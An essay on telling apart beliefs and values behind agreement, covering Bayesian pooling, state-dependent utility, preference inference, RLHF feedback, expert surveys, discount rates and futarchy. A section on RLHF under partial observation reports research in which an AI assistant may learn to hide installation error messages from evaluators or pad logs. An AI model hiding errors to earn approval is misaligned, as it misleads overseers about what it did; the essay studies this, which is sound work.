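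### When people started from different beliefs

If people have a common prior, sharing everything they know would lead them to the same belief, and a good pooling rule is designed to find that belief. If their priors differ, they may share everything and still disagree. More information about the urn would settle Ann and Bob's question, but more evidence might not settle a dispute between people who interpret it differently.

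*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) gives an example of how agreement can conceal a dispute. Two forecasters both give a 50 percent chance of high rainfall in 2025. One thinks a wet year makes the next year more likely to be wet, and the other thinks it makes it less likely. When 2024 turns out wet, the first moves to 80 percent and the second to 20 percent, although neither has any private information. They did agree on 50 percent at first, but they did not share a view of the climate.

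People's priors can still tell the observer whom to trust. Suppose Alice gives a 90 percent chance that there is no outbreak of a disease and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Tests then show that there is an outbreak, without showing how bad it is. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. An observer who hears only their new beliefs, and trusts them equally, will give each possibility 50 percent. One who averaged their original beliefs and then updated would give a severe outbreak

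0.5 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)

or about 91 percent. Yang thinks it is right for the two methods to differ. The second observer knows that Alice considered any outbreak unlikely, and has a reason to trust her less.

This is a reply to Dietrich's 2021 objection that linear pooling gives different results depending on whether averaging or updating comes first. Yang would require both orders to give the same result only when the experts had agreed on the probability of every state that the evidence later rules out, since the evidence then gives no information about which expert is more reliable. Under some further conditions, including Savage's requirement that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome, linear pooling is the only rule that meets this weaker requirement. Geometric pooling gives no result in the outbreak case before the tests, because there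 is no state that both Alice and Bob consider possible.

### Agreeing on a price for incompatible reasons

Disagreement about the details can also cast doubt on a conclusion that everyone accepts. In another of Yang's examples, a buyer asks several experts about an antique. It may be good in either of two ways, G₁ or G₂, in which case buying it is worth 100, or it may be bad, in which case buying it loses 200. If every expert is certain of G₁, the buyer has good reason to buy. If instead some are certain of G₁ and the rest of G₂, they all still value the purchase at 100, but at least some of them are certain of something false.

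No average of their beliefs can reflect this problem, because every average gives a bad antique a probability of zero. A buyer who has begun to doubt the experts must adopt a belief that none of them holds. If b is the probability that the antique is bad, buying is worth

100(1 − b) − 200b = 100 − 300b

so the buyer should refuse if b is above 1/3. This violates the Pareto principle even though there is no conflict of values, since the experts give advice about facts and the buyer supplies the utilities.

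Whether the doubt is reasonable depends on what the experts are good at. Two appraisers may disagree about which workshop made a chair and still be very good at recognising a fake, in which case their dispute hardly affects the price. But if they use the same methods to identify the workshop and to rule out a fake, a mistake about the workshop is a reason to doubt their judgement that the chair is genuine. Yang accepts that deferring to unanimous experts is more plausible when the buyer has good reason to trust the panel as a whole.

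## Whether choices alone can separate beliefs from values

The antique buyer could ask each expert how likely the piece was to be bad. Often, though, an observer learns only which options people prefer. Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy but doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities, and so can only ask them to rank versions of the policy. To average the experts' beliefs, or to find out whether their agreement is spurious, the insurer would have to infer from those rankings what each expert believes and values.

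### How choices yield a probability

Savage's theory separates beliefs from values by comparing bets with the same prize. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if it stays dry, and they choose rain. Since the prizes are identical, the obvious explanation is that they think rain is more likely. To put a number on this belief, we can compare the rain bet with one that pays $100 if a wheel with 100 equal sections lands on a winning section. If the person is indifferent between the two bets when 70 sections win, they give rain a probability of 0.7.

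A bet on rain shows how likely someone thinks rain is only if $100 is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. Someone with a leaking roof might bet on rain because that is when they would need the money. If utility can depend on the state, choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state. We can replace the probabilities P with any others, Q, that rule out the same states, and the choices will stay the same as long as we multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s).

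Ann bet that the oil price would be high. She has x₁ dollars if it is high and x₂ if it is low. Here are two descriptions of her.

| | Probability (high, low) | Utility of x dollars (high, low) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 1/2, 1/2 | 2x, x | x₁ + ½x₂ |
| High price more likely | 2/3, 1/3 | x, x | ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂ |

Ann may think a high oil price is twice as likely as a low one. Or she may think the two are equally likely but find a dollar twice as useful when the price is high, perhaps because she heats her house with oil. Both descriptions lead to the same choices, because expected utility under the first is always two thirds of expected utility under the second.

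The axioms allow for an Ann who heats with oil. They require her to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and she does, since she prefers more money whatever oil costs. The theory would therefore assign her a probability of 2/3 even though she believes it is 1/2. The probability is unique only once we assume that utility is the same in every state. Mongin notes that this usual choice of a constant utility function is to some extent question-begging, a point he credits to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

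### The duel with even chances

This matters for every test that depends on the beliefs or values behind a preference. Suppose Bill also thinks the chances are even but needs money more when oil is cheap. His bet with Ann then insures him, and it passes the no-betting test because both of them want it under a single belief. If an observer may freely choose state-dependent utilities, any trade that everyone involved wants will pass, so the test excludes nothing that the ex ante Pareto principle allows.

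Even the duel looks different. Each man expected 0.10 from fighting because he was so sure of winning. A man who thinks the chances are even, but values victory at 1.7 and death at −1.5, expects just as much:

0.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.10

Two such men have the same belief but want opposite outcomes, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler accept unanimity in that case. To distinguish them from the original duellists, we could ask each man to rank acts in which he wins although his opponent is the better shot. Savage's theory requires such rankings, but nobody can offer a duellist that choice.

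### Asking for more than ordinary choices

A theorist who assumes constant utility gets a definite probability, but the assumption excludes cases, such as life insurance, that economists want to study. Letting utility vary allows for those cases but leaves the probability undetermined. Mongin calls this a dilemma of determination and relevance. Most ways out of it require richer data about each person.

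Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method, which Mongin applies to groups, uses a person's preferences under an assumed belief, which may differ from her own. Suppose Ann would give up at most $2 when oil is cheap to get $1 when it is expensive. We then ask how much she would give up if she thought both prices equally likely. If the answer is still at most $2, money must be worth twice as much to her when oil is expensive, and her actual probability of a high price is 1/2. If it is at most $1, money is worth the same to her at either price, and her actual probability of a high price is 2/3. The method assumes that, for each oil price, she ranks outcomes the same way under the assumed belief as under her own.

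Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of such a question. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the answers are only verbal behaviour, which he thought theorists should ignore because it is unreliable. He relied instead on moral hazard, which here means that people can influence which state occurs.

An example with invented figures shows why this helps. A cabin owner can take a free precaution that makes a fire less likely. Under one insurance contract, she stops taking it when she would have $100,000 without a fire and $120,000 after one, so those two situations are equally good for her. Under another contract, she stops at $110,000 and $140,000. Going from $120,000 to $140,000 after a fire is therefore worth as much to her as going from $100,000 to $110,000 without one. Suppose the precaution is no longer available, and she is offered a trade in which she loses that $10,000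 if there is no fire and gains that $20,000 if there is one. She will accept if she thinks a fire is more likely than not, and refuse if she thinks it is less likely.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, also lets people's actions affect the probabilities. He considers plans that specify which action a person would take, and which bet they would accept, after each possible piece of information. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, these plans determine a unique prior, even if utility depends on what happens.

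Such methods need much more information than a public body usually has, and nobody in Ann's position can influence the oil price. Mongin found no easy alternative among the earlier proposals. He thought they solved only part of the problem, shared the practical difficulties of hypothetical questions, or, like Drèze's, departed even further from standard Bayesian theory.

### Whether there is a belief to find

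If Ann's choices can't show whether she believes the probability is 1/2 or 2/3, perhaps there is no fact about which one she believes. Some theorists regard probability and utility as parts of a formula that represents choices, with no connection to belief or desirability. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether a unanimous preference comes from shared beliefs or shared values, and an observer has no reason to treat the oil bet differently from insurance.

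Gilboa and colleagues reject this view in their work on no-betting dominance, where they call utilities and probabilities "meaningful and qualitatively different objects". They know of no objective way to measure the chance that oil will cost more than $100 next year. But people debate such chances and try to persuade each other, which would be pointless if probabilities were purely subjective. Gilboa and colleagues also accept that someone's willingness to trade usually does not determine a single probability.

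The two descriptions of Ann lead to different predictions about what she would do if a source she fully trusted convinced her that the chances were even. She would no longer expect to gain from the bet if she had wanted it because she believed the probability was 2/3, but she would still want it if her reason was that she heats with oil.

Ordinary evidence, however, might not separate beliefs from values. Suppose Ann reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the price is going to be high. If she gave a high price a probability of 2/3 and valued a dollar equally in both states, her odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and she weights the states 6:1. If she thought the chances were even but counted a dollar double when the price is high, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and she still weights the states 6:1. The two descriptions therefore still predict the same choices. To tell them apart,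 the observer needs to know what probability she ends up with as well as how much the evidence shifted her odds.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that decision theory could not separate desire from belief empirically, any more than everyday explanations of behaviour can. Mongin disagrees, arguing that the theory overcomes some of the limits of everyday explanation. The case of Ann suggests a modest version of this claim, since we can separate her desires from her beliefs if we add information that her ordinary choices don't contain.

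### When people may also choose badly

So far we have assumed that people choose what is best according to their own beliefs and values. Computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behavior, cannot safely assume this, because people make systematic mistakes.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into conduct. The planner includes everything that affects how well the person pursues their goals, including false beliefs. They prove that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct from that reward function. If the warehouse mayor supports the railway, the mayor may want the town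 to prosper and be choosing well, or may want to ruin the town and always choose the option that is worst for that purpose. Watching the mayor make more decisions doesn't help to tell these explanations apart, because both can fit all of them.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a well-meaning mayor from a hostile, incompetent one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Any pair that fits the conduct is enough to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the conduct. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple. One has a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Another has no goals and a planner that just repeats the conduct. Reversing both the reward function and the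 planner, which turns the well-meaning mayor into the hostile, incompetent one, also adds very little to the program.

The explanation we would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is more complex but don't prove it, and their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

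Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions and did not learn them from observation. So if ten observers agree about what the mayor wants, their agreement may only show that they interpret conduct in the same way.

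### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A narrower version of the problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs and developers train the system to produce the kind of output those people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an evaluator who sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges what they see by its expected value under that belief.

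In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without this command, so the evaluator's feedback fixes only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. With invented figures, two raters with quite different values can then give the same feedback:

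| | Success without the command | Success with the command | Probability of the command | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 6 | −2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Second rater | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

The first rater strongly objects to hiding errors and the second doesn't mind, but no number of comparisons between logs like this one would reveal this difference.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's beliefs are known and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the feedback determines the average value of each thing the evaluator might see, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The actual values can still vary in any way that leaves those averages unchanged, as long as the value of a whole run is a sum of the values of the situations it passes through.

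That restriction sometimes removes the ambiguity. In a second example, the installer reports only errors unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, so an empty log may mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. No such sum can produce the only change in values that would leave the feedback unchanged, so the feedback determines the values here.

Standard training ignores the evaluator's beliefs and treats approval of a log as approval of what actually happened. The assistant may then learn to hide errors if the evaluator is too trusting, or to produce needlessly long logs if the evaluator is too suspicious. Lang and colleagues compared this method with one that accounts for those beliefs, using a simulated evaluator in four settings. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while the belief-aware method found it in three settings. The evaluator's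 values remained ambiguous in the fourth setting and in one of the three successful ones, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

In practice, developers would know an evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in modeling those beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values, provided that a correct model of the beliefs would leave no ambiguity about the values.

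### Modelling what evaluators believe

People can't realistically have a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the software works or whether the assistant hid errors. In an early experiment they recall, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known this, they could have interpreted the evaluators' approval as a reason to reward grasping.

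Features also make it easier to see how different information can help. Let r₁ be the value of a working installation and r₂ the additional value, or cost, of hiding errors. The first rater gave the original log a value of 4 and thought it 25 percent likely that the assistant had used the command, so

r₁ + 0.25r₂ = 4

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Now suppose another log makes the rater 50 percent sure that the assistant used the command, and the rater values it at 2. Then

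r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 2

and the only solution is r₁ = 6 and r₂ = −8. The second rater would give both logs a value of 4, which implies that r₂ = 0. Lang and Forré prove the general result: the ambiguity disappears if an evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough that weighted combinations of them can reproduce the features of every possible run.

The calculation requires the two probabilities, 0.25 and 0.5. Without them, different beliefs can again explain the same feedback. Lang and Forré show that developers could instead use a broader model, if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's true beliefs allow. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

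Evaluators may also have beliefs about what a system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, but a car that learns from this preference and then drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

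They tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis included 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video.

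Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to the groups, so the groups probably began with similar values. Participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed their opinion of the car's abilities. But watching a crash may also have changed their values by making them care more about safety.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, addresses cases where an AI system lacks some information about its situation. A chatbot, for example, receives a user's words and clicks but not the user's beliefs or goals, so different situations can produce the same data. The proposed method estimates how likely each hidden situation is at every step of a recorded interaction and learns from comparisons between those estimates, which can help only if the estimates are accurate enough.

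### What another evaluator adds

Suppose ten raters read the original log and all rate it 4. The developers can be more confident that people like the log, but they still can't tell whether the raters mind the assistant hiding errors. Each new rater adds an equation, but their values and beliefs are new unknowns. Even if all ten had the same values and beliefs, the developers would only have ten copies of one equation.

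Giving the raters different information would be more useful. Suppose the assistant did hide errors, and the developers randomly choose five raters to see everything it did. Raters like the first one would now give the run a value of −2, while raters like the second would still give it 4. The developers would not have to estimate what these five believed about the hidden part, because the raters would have seen it. If all five still approved, their approval could not depend on a mistaken belief that the assistant had hidden nothing.

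But the developers would have to choose the right runs. If the assistant had not used the command, the fully informed raters would value the run at 6 and 4. Both kinds of rater would approve, so a simple vote would still hide their disagreement.

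## Asking about facts and values separately

An observer may be able to ask the evaluators how likely they think each state is, how good each outcome would be, and whether they would still want an option if the facts were different. The observer then doesn't have to infer everything from their preferences. The answers can show what an agreement depends on, but people may answer carelessly or dishonestly, and some questions mix facts with values.

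### Paying for honest probabilities

People may have little reason to think hard about a probability or to report it honestly. A scoring rule gives them one by tying their pay to their accuracy. Under the best-known rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, someone who reports a probability of p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the person actually believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

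q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the person does best by reporting exactly q.

But this payment is itself a bet, so it has the same problem as Ann's bet on the oil price. If she finds a dollar twice as useful when the price is high, the report that suits her best is again 2/3, even if she believes the probability of a high price is 1/2. An unpaid question avoids this problem, but the observer has to trust her answer.

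Scoring rules also do little to stop people who care about the decision from misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is multiplied by $100, and a mayor who gives freight a probability of 0.5 reports 0.6 to help the railway's chances. The lie costs the mayor an average of 100 × 0.1² = $1. The observer would do better to ask forecasters who have no stake in the railway.

### Changing the facts in the question

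To learn about people's values, the observer can describe each outcome as certain and ask people to rank them. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. To measure that, the observer could ask each duellist to imagine that a wheel with known chances will decide who wins, and then ask what chance of winning would make him indifferent between fighting and staying at home.

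A man who values victory at 1 and death at −5 needs at least a 5/6 chance of victory to be willing to fight. One who values them at 1.7 and −1.5 needs only 1.5/3.2, or about 47 percent. We could not distinguish these two men by their willingness to fight, but we can by asking each what chance of victory he would need.

It may be enough to ask each man whether he would still fight if the chances were even. The first would expect −2 and refuse, while the second would expect 0.10 and accept. Neither has to put numbers on his beliefs or values, but both have to reason from facts they may not believe, and a man who is sure of his aim may find it hard to imagine being an average shot.

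The observer can also give real information to a random half of the evaluators. Suppose half the residents of a warehouse town see a traffic survey that puts the chance of freight at 10 percent. Random selection makes the two halves similar on average, so any large difference afterwards probably comes from the survey. If the informed half become less confident about freight and less keen on the railway, their support depended at least partly on the forecast. If they become less confident but still want the railway, they probably have some other reason. If their forecasts don't change, they may not trust the survey, and the observer has learned little about why they want the railway.

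A traffic survey is also less likely than the crash video in the experiment with simulated cars to change people's values, so its results are easier to interpret.

### Swapping beliefs

An observer who knows everyone's probabilities and utilities can easily calculate what each person would expect from an option if they kept their own values but adopted someone else's beliefs. The table shows the results for four agreements from earlier sections. The start-up figures are in millions of dollars. For the railway, the warehouse mayor gives freight a probability of 0.9 and the visitors' mayor gives it 0.3.

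| Agreement | First person's values, own beliefs | First person's values, second's beliefs | Second person's values, first's beliefs | Second person's values, own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | +0.10 | −4.10 | −4.10 | +0.10 |
| Start-up (Agnes, Barry) | +4.05 | +1.35 | +3.95 | +0.65 |
| Railway (warehouse mayor, visitors' mayor) | +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Bridge (modernisers, traditionalists) | +3.2 | +0.4 | −6.0 | +1.0 |

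The duellists' figures fall from +0.10 to −4.10 when they swap beliefs, so their agreement depends on their beliefs conflicting. If a row contains only positive figures, as in the start-up case, the people involved would still agree after any exchange of beliefs, and their agreement passes the test based on everyone's beliefs.

Even when the figure is negative, people can still agree after settling their dispute about the facts. For example, the two mayors would both want the railway if they compromised on a probability of 0.5. But the visitors' mayor would oppose it if the warehouse mayor's forecast turned out to be right, so it matters whose forecast is better. The traditionalists have much more to lose if the modernisers are right about the bridge.

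The same calculation can explain a disagreement. Suppose two mayors both depend on warehouses, but one thinks the probability of freight is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.1. The first expects +1.5 from the line and the second expects −0.5. If they swapped beliefs, they would also swap positions, so their dispute is about the facts. It would be about values if each mayor kept their original position after the swap.

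The observer cannot use the table to detect an error that everyone shares, as when two warehouse mayors both overestimate the freight traffic. The observer can add a survey's forecast as another set of beliefs, but this requires evidence from outside the group. The observer should also be cautious about small figures. A duellist who says 85 percent today might have said 83 percent yesterday, and at 83 percent fighting is worth −0.02 to him.

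### Choosing a bullet in Denver

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, asked separately what each bullet would do and how much each effect mattered. Ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, the injuries they caused and the danger to bystanders, while citizens and officials judged how important each of these was.

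Some invented ratings show why this can help. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Limited injury | Safety of bystanders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 60 | 40 | 43 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 30 | 60 | 57 |
| Third option | 70 | 65 | 65 | 67 |

Anyone who accepts these ratings should prefer the third bullet to the standard one, whatever weight they give each column. If they care equally about injuries and bystanders, they should also prefer it to the hollow-point bullet unless they give stopping power more than two thirds of the total weight. The police and their critics could therefore agree on the third bullet without sharing values. Their agreement would not depend on conflicting beliefs, because both sides would use the same ratings.

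In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes applied equal weights to stopping power and injury in the Denver case. This favored a bullet that the experts considered both more effective and less injurious than the standard one, and the city council accepted it. Dawes also presented evidence that simple formulas with equal weights predict numerical results, such as students' grades, better than expert intuition does. Those predictions can be checked against the actual results, but the equal weights in Denver were a compromise between values, and no later measurement can show whether stopping power and injury deserved equal weight.

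The method also makes everyone rely on the same experts. If those experts had underestimated the injuries from one bullet, the error would have affected the result under any weights that took injuries into account. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that policymakers often overlook existing methods for dealing with uncertainty in scientific judgements. Asking the Denver experts for a range of plausible ratings would have been one way to check whether the third bullet's advantage was secure.

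### Why economists disagree about policy

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people usually disagree about economic policy because they predict different consequences. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this idea by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities in 1996. Replies came from 65 labour economists (a 39 percent response rate) and 69 public finance economists (66 percent).

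Each economist rated several policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). They also estimated economic quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose, and answered four questions about their values, including how they would balance efficiency against equity. The table shows the median correlation between each pair of answers, ignoring whether it was positive or negative.

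| Answers compared | Labour economists | Public finance economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and the policies they should affect | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The economists' policy views were much more closely related to their values than to their estimates. Values alone accounted for 51 percent of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage. Estimates of teenage job losses alone accounted for less than 3 percent, and adding them to values made no visible difference. For state funding of schools, however, the predicted effect on test scores accounted for 24 percent of the variation and values for 11 percent.

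These results are evidence against Friedman's view, but the comparison probably favours values. Fuchs and colleagues combined four answers into one measure of values, which evens out some of the random variation in individual answers. For each policy, they often had only one or two relevant estimates. The economists may also have relied on predictions that the survey didn't ask about. Even the simple factual question of what share of wealth the richest 1 percent of households owned was ambiguous, since some respondents may have included pensions while others left them out.

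A weak correlation can also hide the influence of a belief that leads people with different aims to opposite positions. Of the 13 proposals, only a petrol tax increase of 25 cents per gallon had a strong consensus, with at least three quarters of the public finance economists in favour. Fuchs and colleagues point out that someone who wants to raise revenue with little effect on behaviour has more reason to support the tax if drivers hardly respond to prices. Someone who wants to reduce the harm from driving has more reason to support it if they respond strongly. Two economists could therefore agree on the tax because they had opposite aims and opposite estimates, much as the duellists did. The economists' estimates varied widely, but the survey results don't show how many economists agreed for conflicting reasons.

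Fuchs and colleagues also came close to asking about values with the facts fixed. They asked economists whether the government should redistribute more income, then asked them to answer again assuming that redistribution would not reduce efficiency. Average support rose by about 16 points among public finance economists and 12 points among labour economists. Some of the apparent reluctance to redistribute was therefore concern that it would reduce efficiency.

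Fuchs and colleagues inferred from the difference between the two groups that public finance economists value efficiency more highly than labour economists do. But support would also be higher among public finance economists if they thought redistribution was more wasteful. When asked directly about efficiency and equity, public finance economists averaged 55 and labour economists 48, which supports the inference about values, though only weakly. The two groups' typical estimates of how men's working hours respond to wages were also very similar, which suggests that they did not differ greatly on at least one of the relevant facts.

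The labour survey also included a small experiment. A random half of the questionnaires asked for the estimates before the policy views. The order significantly affected only one answer. Economists who gave their estimates first were less likely to support higher welfare payments to families with children. The experiment gave the economists no new information, so it doesn't show how they would have responded to better evidence.

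### What goes into a discount rate

A public body that weighs present costs against distant benefits needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. A pound received in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1 percent as at 5 percent.

One standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule, combines ethical judgements with a forecast:

discount rate = δ + η × g

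Here δ is how much less people's well-being counts for each year it lies in the future, simply because it comes later. The growth rate g is a forecast of how fast consumption per person will grow, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If future people will be richer, a higher η gives them a weaker claim on today's resources.

Two economists can therefore agree on a rate for conflicting reasons, as in this invented example.

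| | δ | η | Growth forecast | Own rate | Rate with the other's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 0% | 2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Second economist | 1% | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |

Both economists would approve a safe project that returned 3 percent a year. But the first would reject it after accepting the second's forecast, because 3 percent would no longer be enough.

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked experts for each of these components and for an overall rate. They contacted 627 researchers who had published on the subject, and 185 gave numerical answers. Recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. When asked for the lowest and highest rates they could accept, 77 percent gave a range that included 2 percent.

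Despite that agreement, the experts differed widely on the components. The most common value for δ was zero, but the average was 1.1 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Growth forecasts ranged from −2 to 5 percent. The experts also differed over how much ethics should matter. On average, they gave 62 percent of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38 percent to forecasts of financial returns. Experts who relied entirely on forecasts tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on ethics.

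The components often didn't add up to the experts' recommendations. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's answers into the formula, the average result was 3.48 percent, compared with an average recommendation of 2.27 percent. The calculated and recommended rates matched for only 36 experts. Many experts explained that they had also considered factors such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods. Asking only about δ, η and g would therefore have missed much of their reasoning, so separating facts from values helps only if the questions cover the considerations people use.

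### Why forecasts and ethical views need different averages

The economist Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate to use for climate projects. His question didn't specify whether he wanted an ethical judgement or a forecast. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, show that how one should combine the answers depends heavily on which of the two they are.

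Suppose half of 100 experts favour a discount rate of 1 percent and half favour 7 percent. If these are ethical views, asking more people will only measure the disagreement more precisely. Weitzman's method calculates what a future pound is worth at each expert's rate and averages the results. A pound in 100 years is worth about 37 pence at 1 percent and 0.1 pence at 7 percent. The average is about 18 pence, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.7 percent. This is close to the lower rate because the values at the higher rate add almost nothing to the average.

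If the experts are instead trying to forecast the same future interest rate, their errors can cancel out. For n independent and unbiased forecasts with a variance of σ², Freeman and Groom derive the following rate for a payment H years away:

average forecast − ½ × σ² × H / n

The average in this example is 4 percent, σ is 3 percentage points, and both H and n are 100. The correction is less than 0.05 percentage points, so the rate is about 3.96 percent. At that rate the future pound is worth about 2 pence, which means the same 100 answers have produced values that differ by a factor of more than nine.

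Experts rarely make independent errors, because they read the same research. Freeman and Groom therefore also consider the case where Weitzman's survey contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts. Even then, treating the answers as ethical views instead of forecasts triples the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon.

They admit that their treatment of ethical views is contentious. Majority voting, for example, could lead to the median rate instead of the average. The case for averaging differs between forecasts and ethical views. An average of forecasts can be closer to the truth than most of the individual ones, while an average of ethical views is a compromise, and its merits depend on whether it treats people fairly.

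### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes building this separation into government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could start from national income and add factors such as health, leisure, inequality and the environment. People would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law if the bets clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

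To evaluate a new railway, one market would estimate future welfare if the government built the line, and another would estimate it if the government didn't. Once the government decided, the market for the rejected option would cancel its bets and refund them. The remaining bets would pay out according to how welfare turned out.

Hanson argues that people who know little have a reason to stay out of such markets, while those who spot a mistake can profit from correcting it. He cites markets that have outperformed official forecasts, including betting markets that predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company did. Traders can also learn from each other's prices, as Ann and Bob learned from each other's answers about the urn. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines values and information, and that he wanted to replace only the information part.

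The main objection is that these markets may not measure what a policy would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight points out that a conditional bet estimates what will happen if people observe a decision, which can differ from what the decision would cause.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Welfare will be 110 if it is strong and 90 if it is weak, and a railway would reduce welfare by 5 either way. The government will build the line with a probability of 80 percent in a strong economy and 20 percent in a weak one. If traders learn that the government has built the line, they will think there is an 80 percent chance that the economy is strong. The two markets will therefore estimate

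With the line: 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 85 = 101

Without the line: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94

The markets make the line look 7 points better, although the line would do harm. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives a similar example in which a change of leader in North Korea could affect both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the prices can be conditional on random decisions. Suppose the government sometimes tosses a coin to decide whether to build the railway, and bets count only when it does. The state of the economy then can't affect the decision, so the estimates become 95 with the railway and 100 without it. But the government must sometimes be willing to build a railway that traders expect to be harmful, and if it tosses the coin only rarely, most bets will be cancelled.

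*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem is more basic than these examples suggest, because the examples rely on some cause outside the market. Hanson's proposal also faces many practical questions, and Hanson (2013) considers 33 design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*. As with Ann's oil bet, market prices may reflect when traders most need money as well as what they believe.

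Voters would also have to agree on a precise measure of welfare, although people who agree on a policy often disagree about what makes it good. Under this system, a policy that every voter wanted could fail because traders in the market predicted a worse result. Someone who values consent for its own sake will object to this, while an ex post theorist may see it as an advantage.

### Where facts and values overlap

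All these methods assume that people can separate their values from their factual estimates. In the economists' survey, the two were related more often than chance would explain. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that people's values may influence their estimates, or that their estimates may influence what they report as their values. For example, someone who thinks redistribution is very wasteful may say they care little about equality when they mean that achieving it wastes too much. Under the second explanation, a question about equality is a very general policy question.

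Fuchs and colleagues doubt this, partly because the economists' answers about values were much more closely related to each other than their policy views were, but they admit that a decisive test is hard to devise. The opposite influence is also hard to rule out, and psychologists have studied it in scientists as well as the public. MacCoun (1998) reviews research on how people's commitments can affect how they interpret evidence in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*. Even a sincere expert may give a probability that reflects what they want.

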